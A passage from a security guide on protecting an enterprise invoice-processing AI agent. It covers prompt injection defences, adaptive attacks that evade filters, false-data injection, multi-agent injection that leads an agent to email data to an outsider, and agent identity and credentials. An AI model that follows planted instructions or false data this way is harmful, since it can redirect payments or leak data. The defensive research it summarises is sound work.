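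A bounded and resilient agent has only the access its purpose requires and fails in a way its designers chose. For example, an invoice agent's account should not be able to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent should pass an invoice to a person when the purchasing database does not respond. To test the access limits, the tester sends forbidden commands from the agent's account directly to the payment system, because the model may refuse a command that the account is allowed to carry out. The tester also disconnects the database in a test environment to check that the agent passes the invoice to a person.

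The principle of transparency and verifiability covers records, monitoring and the origin of components. One requirement could be that someone outside the team can trace any payment to the invoice, user, model version and instructions behind it. Another could be that the agent will not start with unapproved components. The tester checks the first requirement by picking ten payments and trying to trace them, and the second by changing one line of the approved instructions and trying to start the agent.

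### Why filtering alone does not stop prompt injection

A filter checks text before the agent reads it and removes or flags anything that looks like an attack. Filters are popular because a team can add one to a finished agent. But most evidence that they work comes from tests with a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can rewrite an attack that fails.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. They used AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which an agent does simulated office, travel and banking tasks with attacks planted in the data it reads. The fixed attack was the benchmark's standard one. For the adaptive attack, a second model rewrote the text over six rounds, given only whether earlier attempts had worked. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones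 succeeded.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model that is easily misled. On newer models, the adaptive attacks got past the same filter less often: 5.1% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini, 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The lower rates are partly due to the models themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of the fixed attacks with no defence at all, so any filter tested on it would have seemed very effective.

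The filter also removed text the agents needed. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 89.5% without it. A team can make a filter less strict so that agents complete more of these tasks, but more attacks will probably get through.

Filters do worst when the user relies on a document to specify the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini beat the PIGuard filter in 54.2% of such cases, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. A malicious entry on a to-do list looks much like a genuine one. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by giving more specific instructions. "Prepare a payment for this invoice to the account on file" leaves an attacker less room than "deal with the emails in this inbox".

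An attack may also contain no instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested false information disguised as data the agent trusts, such as the name of a message's sender. Only 0.2% of ordinary injections succeeded against their GPT-5.2 agent without an added defence, while the false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. A filter from Meta detected none of the 108 false-data attacks because it looks for instructions, which they did not contain.

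A filter is still worth having as one layer among several, particularly if it costs little. But the team should design the rest of the agent assuming that some attacks will get past the filter.

### Designs that limit what an injection can do

One approach is to separate the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the programmer Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern. A planning model sees the user's request and chooses the tools, but never sees the documents. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools, so it cannot send money even if a hidden line in an invoice tells it to.

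CaMeL is a stricter version of this design, in which the planning model writes a short program before the invoice is opened. The program might fetch the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the supplier's number and the amount, look up the supplier's bank account in the purchasing database, compare the amount with the purchase order and draft a payment. The invoice can affect which planned branch the program takes, for example if its amount does not match the order, but it cannot add a step.

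An attacker could still make the quarantined model return a false value, which the program would then use. CaMeL therefore also labels each value with its origin, carries the label through every calculation and checks a policy before each tool call. The manufacturer's policy could require the account number in a payment to come from the supplier record. A number taken from an invoice would then fail the check, however convincing the invoice was.

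Choi and colleagues found that separating the models without any tracking reduced the success rate of false-data attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%. Adding tracking in its normal mode lowered it only to 23.1%, because a bug made some values lose their labels. The strict mode, which also follows indirect influence, stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

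A simpler design is to have the agent list its steps before it reads anything untrusted and then keep to them. This prevents an invoice from adding a step, such as emailing a stranger, but false data in the invoice can still send the planned payment to the wrong account. In the same tests, a plan-based design called IsolateGPT let 40.7% of the false-data attacks succeed.

A sandbox restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. It is valuable for a coding agent, which might otherwise run an attacker's program on a company server. It does less for the invoice agent, whose most damaging action is one it is allowed to take. Rules on individual tool calls help that agent more, because they can limit the amount or recipient of a payment. Progent, a system that applies such rules, let through 22.2% of the false-data attacks and reduced the share of tasks completed only from 86.5%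 to 81.4%.

Ma and colleagues tested several of these designs on the same tasks. In each pair in the table, the first number is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack. The second is the success rate of the fixed or adaptive attack, whichever succeeded more often.

| Defence | Type | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.2 / 8.7 | 89.5 / 22.6 | 70.2 / 1.8 |
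| PIGuard | Filter | 47.4 / 5.1 | 45.6 / 10.5 | 47.4 / 0.8 |
| DataFilter | Filter | 71.9 / 4.6 | 91.2 / 14.7 | 68.4 / 1.5 |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 73.7 / 1.8 | 78.9 / 4.6 | 63.2 / 0.5 |
| DRIFT | Plan based on the request, with a model checking for conflicts | 50.9 / 1.0 | 59.6 / 2.8 | 45.6 / 1.5 |
| CaMeL | Separate models and tracked data | 52.6 / 1.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 0.5 |

There were only 57 ordinary tasks, so a single task changes the first figure by almost two points. Small differences therefore mean little, but large ones are informative. CaMeL reduced usefulness by 25 to 51 points, while Progent reduced it by at most 11 and stopped most attacks. Progent's advantage did not carry over to a set of more open-ended tasks, where it reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7%.

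The 16 banking tasks are the closest to the invoice agent's work, and no attack on them got past CaMeL with any of the five models in the study. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed seven of these tasks with CaMeL and nine without it, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed six with it and fifteen without it. An invoice process is more repetitive than these benchmarks, so engineers could write its plan by hand and the agent would probably fail fewer tasks, although none of these studies tested such an agent.

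CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the database could not affect the agent that read it or the coordinator. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers propose sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and never with the separate channels. Even a 0.2% success rate gives a payment system reason to use separate channels.

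Human approval is the usual last safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need it. CoSAI warns that relying on approval too much tires people and turns the safeguard into "security theater". Reviewers also need accurate information. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a monitoring model referred 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a person, but for 13 of them it gave a reason unrelated to the attack. These studies did not measure how long approvals take or how many bad actions people catch, so the burden and benefit of human approval are less certain than those of the other controls.

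The best design for the invoice agent is probably one that follows a fixed plan, uses a quarantined model to read invoices, takes bank details only from the supplier record and has an employee release each payment. The approval screen should show the account on file, the date it last changed and the account printed on the invoice. It should take these directly from the source systems, not from the agent's summary.

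### Checking models, tools and data from outside

A system with a safe design can still include a compromised component. An attacker might replace a model file, publish a harmful connector under a name similar to a trusted one, or give a tool a persuasive description that makes agents choose it over others. The six agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, a registry of third-party components, and tool descriptions free of persuasive language.

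The basic record is a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program with their versions and suppliers. For an AI system, the list should also include the model, any data used to fine-tune it, the standing instructions, the tools and the document collections the agent searches. When researchers report a flaw in a connector, the company can use the list to find every agent that uses it. The agencies refer buyers to US guidance on these inventories and to a G7 paper on extending them to AI.

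Signing shows whether a component, such as a model, has changed. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, the company's system computes the hash again and checks the signature. For agents that need higher assurance, CoSAI recommends a signed manifest with the hash, the version and the signer's identity, along with attestation that the running code matches. If the check fails, the agent loses its ability to take high-impact actions.

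A signature shows who approved a model file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show whether the model is safe, because a developer can also sign a model trained on poisoned data. A customer that uses a model over the internet never receives the file, so it cannot check the signature. It can only request a specific version, ask the supplier for evidence and run its own tests.

The agencies point to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework for the development process. NIST adapted it to generative AI in SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adding practices for protecting training data and model weights from theft and tampering, and for checking the integrity of data before training or fine-tuning. SP 800-218A is meant for companies that produce models, build them into software or buy the resulting products. The manufacturer would mostly use it to decide what to ask its model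 supplier, such as who can alter the weights and how the supplier would detect a change. It does not cover operating a finished system, so following it does not make the invoice agent's permissions or approvals safe.

### Testing with attackers who adapt

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed in January 2025 that fixed tests can be misleading. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks at the time. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task, such as handling email, and encountered data containing instructions to do something harmful.

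The team and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks the team had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. Both targeted the same model, so the difference shows how much an attacker gains by studying the target. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and messaging environments, which they were not designed for.

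Repeating each attack 25 times also raised CAISI's average success rate from 57% to 80% across five harmful tasks, including running a malicious program and stealing files. Success rates varied widely between tasks, so an average can hide the result that matters most to a company, such as how often an attacker can redirect a payment.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test since then, a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants hijacked every model at least once.

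CAISI's 81% success rate and the competition's 0.5% are not directly comparable. CAISI reported the best attack its experts found, whereas the competition averaged every attempt, including beginners' failures. Participants also had to conceal the attack, which made success harder. But they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. Participants hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

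Good models now resist well-known attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack almost never works on Claude Haiku 4.5, and ordinary prompt injections rarely work on GPT-5.2. Attackers who adapt still succeed, though less often, and false data can work where injected instructions fail. The competition's models date from 2025 and developers have since released stronger ones, so a company should not use these rates for its current model.

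An attack with a low success rate can still succeed if it is repeated many times. If each hostile email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 emails would be 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but an invoice agent may receive 200 emails in a day, and sending them costs an attacker almost nothing.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more robust, so a company choosing a model cannot assume that a more capable one is harder to hijack. Attacks that beat the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was rare. Dziemian and colleagues found that the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on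 nine models. A team can therefore make its tests more demanding by using attacks that have beaten a robust model.

The manufacturer's own tests should use its real tools, with harmless copies of its payment and supplier systems. Testers should be free to revise attacks that fail and should repeat those that nearly work. They should report each harmful outcome separately, so that "changed the bank account" is not averaged with "sent a harmless email". They should also use the model's credentials to attempt every forbidden action, as though the model had already been hijacked. The manufacturer can require zero failures in these tests, because permissions either block an action or do not, but it cannot realistically require the same when testing whether the model itself resists attacks.

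### Deciding on release

A release gate is a point at which a system cannot go into use until someone has checked the evidence and agreed. It should be reserved for choices that are costly to reverse or that the development team should not make alone. For the invoice agent, these are:

- the agent's classification, and the reasons for using an agent on high-risk work
- which actions it may take alone and which need an employee
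- whether text from outside can determine who receives a payment
- whether the components match the approved inventory
- whether the permission tests passed, and which hijacking attacks still succeed
- whether staff have halted the agent and restored an earlier version in a drill
- who accepts the remaining risk, and until when

The team can decide how replies are worded and how screens are laid out, except for the layout of the screen where employees approve payments.

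An organisation can approve an agent for limited use first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them again after failures. The manufacturer could start by having the agent prepare drafts alongside the clerk's, with no connection to the payment system. It could then connect a few long-standing suppliers and later add the rest. Before seeing the results of each phase, the team should write down one condition for moving on and another for going back.

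Gates easily turn into paperwork. A company may use the same form for every AI system, so the team behind a lunch-menu chatbot answers the same ninety questions as the team behind the invoice agent. Both teams learn to copy old answers. They can also answer yes to questions such as "Has the team considered prompt injection?" without anyone being able to check. The reviewer may see the form only a day before launch, when a refusal would embarrass an executive. Delinea's survey suggested that reviewers often have reason to expect to be overruled when security conflicts with speed.

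No study cited here has compared release gates, so the remedies rest on practical judgement. The most useful is to ask for a test result instead of an assurance. For example, reviewers can ask for the log showing that the payment system refused the agent's request, which is harder to fake than a ticked box and takes less time to read. Software can run the permission tests and signature checks automatically and block the release if they fail, leaving people to judge the remaining risks. An agent's risk classification should determine the length of its review, so that low-risk agents pass quickly. Counting how often the gate has delayed or changed a release also helps, because if it has done neither in two years, the reviewers are probably approving releases without examining them.

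### Repeating the work when something changes

Approval applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and data. A change to any of them can invalidate earlier test results, but repeating every check after each edit would encourage people to hide their edits. The team can decide beforehand which checks each kind of change requires.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Ordinary invoice tests, all hijacking tests, signature or version check |
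| Edited standing instructions | Ordinary invoice tests and a short set of hijacking tests |
| New or altered tool | Threat model, component checks, permission tests, hijacking tests through that tool |
| New source of documents | Threat model, labels for the data's origin, hijacking tests through that source |
| More autonomy, such as automatic small payments | Everything, starting with the classification |

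An outside supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name, or the maker of a connector may rewrite its tool description, which can alter the agent's behaviour even if the connector's code stays the same. The manufacturer should request fixed versions where suppliers offer them, and store a hash of each tool description so that software can block a changed one until someone has reviewed it. Where a supplier offers no fixed version, a small set of nightly invoice and hijacking tests may at least reveal the change by morning.

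## Registering agents and giving each its own identity

A release gate can only stop agents that someone submits for review. It never sees a personal agent that an employee connects to the company's mail system, or an agent that a supplier adds to a product the company already uses. The company therefore has to look for its agents before it can register them or give them identities.

### Finding the agents a company already has

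Security staff can search five kinds of record, each of which misses some agents.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Computers that contact model providers or MCP servers | Agents inside a supplier's service, laptops on home networks, models that run locally |
| Sign-in grants | Agents that employees have allowed into a mailbox or calendar through OAuth | Agents that use an API key or an employee's own open session |
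| Cloud accounts | Agent services, running programs and their service accounts | Accounts that a team opened with its own payment card |
| Code repositories | Agent libraries, tool settings, keys left in code | Agents that people build without writing code |
| Purchasing records | Subscriptions to products that contain agents | Free tools, and agents added to products after purchase |

Some of these records also produce false leads. Encrypted traffic shows that a laptop contacted a model provider, but not whether the contact came from an agent or from an employee using a chatbot. A repository may contain an agent that nobody has started. Sign-in grants are probably the best place to begin, because they show which agents can already reach company data and who approved that access.

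In the Omdia survey that BeyondTrust commissioned, Thiemann found that 59% of organisations were prioritising agents from cloud providers, 58% agents inside software services and 32% assistants on employees' desktops. A search of an organisation's own network would miss many of these. Organisations had 22 agent projects on average, and TechTarget puts the average at 16 for those with fewer than 1,000 employees. One project can involve many agents, so organisations probably have more agents than projects.

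In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and half of those had done so more than once (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). They most often found these agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%). Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents.

The alliance's headline claim is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents described agents they had already found. Organisations that found some may have searched harder than those that found none. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Still, unknown agents are clearly common, and an organisation's confidence is a poor measure of how many it has yet to find.

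Few organisations keep a constantly updated list of their agents. Strata Identity (2026) reports that 21% of respondents to the alliance's earlier survey, which found low confidence in existing IAM systems, maintained a real-time inventory of active agents. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned that survey in autumn 2025.

### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two searches. Suppose a search of sign-in grants finds 300 agents and a search of network traffic finds 250, with 200 on both lists. Together they have found 300 + 250 − 200 = 350 agents. The traffic search found 200 of the 300 agents on the grants list, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all agents, the total would be 250 ÷ (2/3) = 375, and about 25 would still be missing. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking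 one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation works only if being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. Suppose another 100 agents run inside a supplier's sales software and sign in with API keys. Neither search can find them, so the lists and their overlap stay the same. The estimate is still 375, although the true total is 475.

The estimate is also too low when both lists are likely to miss the same agents. A busy agent with many users tends to appear on both lists, while one that runs twice a year may appear on neither. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimated total.

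Poor matching, by contrast, inflates the estimate. If the two lists use different names for the same agents and an analyst recognises only 150 of the 200 matches, the estimate rises to 500. With careful matching, 375 is probably a minimum. Searches that tend to miss different agents, such as those of purchasing records and code repositories, give a better estimate. Asking employees which agents they use, and promising not to punish them for answering, also helps.

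### What the registry records

Each agent the company decides to keep goes into the agent registry, its authoritative list of agents. The manufacturer's entry for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | Invoice agent, active |
| Owner | Finance director; technical contact, product team lead |
| Purpose | Prepare payments for invoices that match a purchase order; answer buyers' questions about orders |
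| Model and code | Model name and fixed version; hashes of the code and standing instructions |
| Tools | Mail (read), purchasing database (read), payment system (draft only) |
| Data | Invoices, supplier contracts, bank details |
| Risk class | High capability, high risk |
| Permitted identities | One for production, another for testing |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

CoSAI recommends most of these fields, including the identities an agent may use when it runs. Recording the agent's purpose, tools and data lets a reviewer judge whether its access still makes sense. The purpose has to be narrow enough to rule out some access, since "help the finance department" would justify almost any. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which covers the Token Security survey, reports that 59% of organisations clearly document what their agents are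 for.

If an agent's registration has an expiry date, its owner has to decide whether to keep it. The registry can send the finance director a warning a month ahead. If nobody responds, it can withdraw the agent's permission to draft payments but still let it answer buyers' questions. Suppliers may then be paid late, but somebody will notice that the permission has lapsed.

People forget to update lists they maintain by hand. The company can prevent some missed updates by having its identity system refuse credentials to any agent without an active entry in the registry, which also gives developers a practical reason to register their agents. An unregistered agent could still use an employee's account or an API key from an outside service, so the company has to keep searching for agents and comparing the results with the registry.

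The systems that manage agents' identities also need protection. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* describes a flaw that the security company Silverfort found in Microsoft Entra ID, a widely used identity system. Someone with only the role for administering agents could become the owner of an unrelated service account, add a credential and sign in as that account, gaining any high privileges it had.

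### From creation to retirement

CoSAI describes an automated way to create an agent's identity. The company's build system assembles and signs the agent's code. The system that starts the agent then requests a new identity from the identity service, including the details of the signed code. A secrets manager supplies any credentials when the agent starts, so nobody has to store them in the code.

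The agent may also need accounts in several applications. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) is a standard for creating, changing and closing accounts automatically. When the invoice agent's registry entry becomes active, the identity system can send the purchasing application a request to create an account with a particular name and role. Later requests can change the role or deactivate the account. Booth and colleagues consider SCIM a possible way to manage agents' identities across systems, but note that it doesn't authenticate agents or authorise their actions.

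SCIM's standard record types are users and groups, so a company has to store an agent as a kind of user or define an extra type. Some applications don't support SCIM. Others may deactivate an account but still accept a token they issued earlier, so closing the account has to include cancelling its tokens.

When the finance director leaves, the agent should keep its identity and history, and the new director should be listed in the registry as the agent's owner. The new owner should confirm the agent's purpose, access and remaining risks before accepting it. The handover is much harder if the agent runs under the old director's personal account. Closing that account on the director's last day would stop supplier payments, so someone may be tempted to leave it open.

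To retire the agent, the company cancels the agent's tokens and certificates, erases its private keys, closes its accounts and withdraws any authority it passed to other agents. The company also has to decide what happens to the agent's stored data. CoSAI recommends marking the identity as retired and keeping its logs for as long as the company's retention rules require. An investigator may need them a year later to find out which agent prepared a payment.

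Retirement seems to be the weakest stage in managing agents. In the Token Security survey, 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired their agents. Forgotten agents may still have valid credentials that nobody monitors.

### How an agent proves its identity

The simplest credential is a shared API key. Several programs send the same secret string, and the payment system accepts any request that includes it. The logs cannot show which program made a request, and replacing a stolen key means updating every program that uses it.

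If each agent has its own service account, the company can see what each agent's account did and disable it without stopping anything else. But the agent still has to store a password or key somewhere, and a thief who copies it can use it from another computer.

Workload identity removes the need to store that secret. A workload is a running program, such as the invoice agent's process on a particular server. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for naming workloads and issuing them cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE works roughly as follows.

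1. A SPIRE helper program on the server proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. The invoice agent asks the helper for an identity. It does not send a password.
3. The helper asks the operating system about the process that made the request, such as which user started it and which software image it came from.
4. If the answers match a rule that an administrator registered earlier, the process receives a short-lived certificate with the invoice agent's name and a matching private key.
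5. The agent uses the private key to prove its identity to the payment system, which checks that the company's SPIRE server signed the certificate.
6. The helper renews the certificate before it expires.

SPIRE can issue a signed token instead of a certificate where an application needs one. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources in *AI Identity* and rated SPIFFE and related workload standards ready for production. They rated OAuth only a partial answer to agents' needs, mainly because it does not handle long chains of delegation.

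An attacker who controls the operating system can deceive the helper about which program is running. Hardware attestation makes this much harder. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that other software cannot read. The hardware creates a key pair there and signs a report that links the public key to a hash of the loaded code. An attestation service compares this hash with the approved one and, if they match, issues a short-lived token that the payment system checks. CoSAI reserves hardware-backed identities for high-capability, high-risk agents, which include the invoice agent.

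The hash can also cover the model if the company itself runs it in the protected environment. With a hosted model, the manufacturer can attest only its own code and standing instructions.

Organisations use a mixture of these methods. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 52% said their organisations used an application or workload identity for agents, 43% a shared or generic service account, 36% a dedicated identity for each agent and 31% a human user's identity. The report concludes that "most" agents borrow an identity, but the survey counted organisations, not agents, so it cannot show whether most agents do.

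The survey's best-known figure is that only 32% of organisations could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, leaves out "very", but some of the other 68% may be able to tell agents' actions from people's fairly well. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

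Engineering time may explain some of the shortcuts, since a developer with a deadline can copy a shared key in a minute. In the same survey, 27% said that authentication for a typical agent took at least four days of engineering work to set up and maintain, 17% said it took less than a day, and 32% did not know.

### How long a stolen credential remains useful

Suppose a thief copies a key that the company replaces every 90 days. If the theft happens at a random time and nobody notices it, the key will work for another 45 days on average. A ten-minute token stolen the same way will work for another five minutes on average, so the thief can use the key for nearly 13,000 times as long. The thief can still do damage in five minutes, since a program that makes ten requests a second could make 3,000 of them.

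Short-lived tokens lose this advantage if an attacker can obtain new ones. An attacker who controls the invoice agent's server can ask the SPIRE helper for a new token every ten minutes, just as the agent does. If the company takes 30 days to notice, the attacker has 30 days of access with either kind of credential. The same is true if the attacker steals a long-lived secret that the agent exchanges for short-lived tokens. Once the company regains control of the server, short lifetimes help again, because copied tokens soon expire, while a copied key works until someone replaces it.

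Companies can make renewal harder to abuse by tying each token to a private key that never leaves the hardware, so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. They can also require attestation at every renewal, which should catch an attacker who has altered the agent's code but will not catch one who sends requests through the running agent without changing its code.

The model should not have access to credentials. In Baron's report, 81% of respondents agreed that a manipulated prompt could make an agent reveal them. This figure reflects opinion rather than recorded incidents, but the precaution takes little effort. The model chooses a tool call, and separate code then adds the token.

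The theft of Drift's tokens in 2025 shows that replacing tokens every 90 days may achieve little. The attackers needed ten days, and a fixed 90-day schedule would have had only about a one in nine chance of replacing the tokens during that time.

Even so, many organisations do not keep to that schedule. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% fail to rotate the majority of their non-human credentials every 90 days, and that 8% rotate more than 75% of them that often. The 92% appears to be everyone outside the 8%, so it may include organisations that do rotate a majority, such as 60%, every 90 days.

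Greene's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026) says, more usefully, that 59% of respondents to the same survey rotate fewer than half of these credentials each quarter. Another 15% don't know their rate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. If those groups do not overlap, about 18% rotate between half and three-quarters. The magazine shortened the headline figure to 92% failing to rotate machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, which could suggest that they rotate none.

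The SANS survey had more than 500 respondents, 85% of them in the United States. Sponsors paid for it but had no role in its design or analysis, which makes it more independent than the surveys that vendors helped to write. It covers all non-human identities, so it does not show how companies treat agents in particular.

In Baron's figures, which do concern agents, 20% of respondents said that their agents' credentials changed continuously or with each use, 17% said daily or weekly, and 21% said monthly or less often. Another 9% said rarely or never, and 33% were unsure. Those who were unsure may be the most worrying group, because they would not know how long a stolen credential could remain useful.

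Infosecurity Magazine reports that organisations avoid rotating credentials because they fear breaking service accounts. An old program may stop working if someone changes its password and forgets to update it in one of the places it is stored. Automatic renewal avoids this, but makes every agent depend on the service that issues the tokens. If tokens last ten minutes and that service fails for an hour, the invoice agent stops working. The company needs a backup issuer or a plan for employees to handle urgent payments.

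### Agent, running instance or task

On a busy day, the manufacturer may run five copies of the invoice agent at once. They could share one identity or have one each, or the company could create a new identity for every invoice.

A single identity for the whole agent is the easiest kind to own and review. The finance director can answer for one invoice agent, and its history continues when its server or model version changes. But if the agent runs as five copies that all sign in with that identity and an attacker takes over one, the company cannot tell from the logs which one it was and may have to stop them all.

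Giving each instance of an agent its own identity lets an analyst isolate a compromised instance. This suits agents that handle sensitive data, but it creates too many short-lived records for a manager to review one by one. Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous workloads. Each instance therefore needs a link to the registered agent it belongs to.

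Giving an agent a new identity for each task limits damage further, since a credential for one invoice is of little use for another. But it also makes long-term patterns harder to see. Over a year, an agent that makes one small error a week would look like 52 unrelated identities with one error each.

CoSAI recommends that each agent keep one identity throughout its lifecycle, but also that each running instance have its own. A company can follow both recommendations by keeping the agent's lasting identity in the registry, giving each running instance its own certificate, and including the current task in each token. An agent that moves to a new model version would keep its identity but get a new version number, while an agent with a substantially different purpose would need a new registry entry.

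CoSAI is less consistent about groups of agents. It tells organisations to get rid of shared accounts when they begin registering agents, but also describes a pattern where collaborating agents share a service account and carry a group label. A company that uses this pattern should still give each agent its own identifier in the logs, or it will be unable to tell them apart.

NIST left this question open in its February 2026 concept paper. In it, Booth and colleagues also asked whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They are considering several standards, including SPIFFE and SCIM.

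The proposed project covers agents inside organisations, where owners have the most control. Its initial scope leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources and systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions. It would therefore cover the invoice agent but not a supplier's agent that writes to it. NIST would build an example in its laboratories with commercial products and base a practical guide on it.

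Comments closed on 2 April with more than 600 responses, which show strong interest in the subject but not agreement about the answers. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement for a talk on 10 November, describes the demonstration project as still planned. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has since replaced the fixed comment period with rolling feedback and released a summary of the comments (NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Companies can therefore work from NIST's October design principles, but they do not yet have the tested example.

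### What a valid identity does not prove

A valid identity shows which agent made a request, but not whether an attacker's text prompted the request. Otsuka and colleagues describe this limit in workload identity, which shows that a trusted process is running but not what it will do next.

More frequent checks do not solve this, because attestation compares the code and model with approved versions, and a prompt injection changes neither. It changes only the text the model reads, which is different for every invoice anyway.

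An agent's identity still helps the company find and stop it afterwards, but the payment system also has to check the action the agent requests and for whom.

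## Limiting what an agent may do and on whose behalf

The invoice agent works under different authority at different times. At night it reads new emails and matches invoices with purchase orders, a job the company has given to the agent itself. In the morning Ana, an accounts payable analyst, asks it to prepare payments, and it acts for her. Later a buyer asks why a delivery costs so much, and it acts for the buyer.

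CoSAI separates an agent's own rights, which the company grants to the agent directly, from delegated rights, which the agent uses on behalf of someone else. When the agent acts for a user, each system should check the permissions of both. The agent can then do only what these three sets have in common:

agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ permissions delegated for the task

For example, Ana may release payments but the agent may not, so the agent cannot release one on Ana's behalf. When the agent answers a buyer, it can open only the contracts that buyer is allowed to open.

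*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If an agent that makes a payment for Ana impersonates her, its credential identifies only Ana, and the payment system cannot tell the two apart. Under delegation, the credential identifies both, which shows that the agent made the request and that Ana authorised it. If a payment goes to a criminal's account and the agent was impersonating Ana, the log will show that she made the payment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used identity standards, reports that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them.

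### How OAuth passes on a user's authority

When Ana asks the agent to prepare payments, OAuth works roughly as follows.

1. The agent sends Ana to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
2. Ana signs in there and agrees to what the agent wants to do. The company can also settle this in advance by policy, so that employees do not see a consent screen for every tool.
3. The server gives the agent's code an access token, a signed and usually short-lived credential.
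4. The code attaches the token to each request it sends to the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the token is meant for it and whether the token covers the request.

The token from Ana's session may grant more access than a single payment requires. The agent can trade it for a narrower one through token exchange. It sends the authorisation server two tokens, Ana's and one that proves the agent's own identity, and specifies the system and permissions it needs. The server checks both tokens and may look in Ana's for a field listing who is allowed to act for her. It then issues a new token that is valid only for the payment system.

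The token exchange standard lets the server decide whether the new token identifies both the agent and the person it acts for. A company can therefore use token exchange and still have agents that impersonate people, so its engineers should inspect a token to check. They should also make the server authenticate whoever requests an exchange. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

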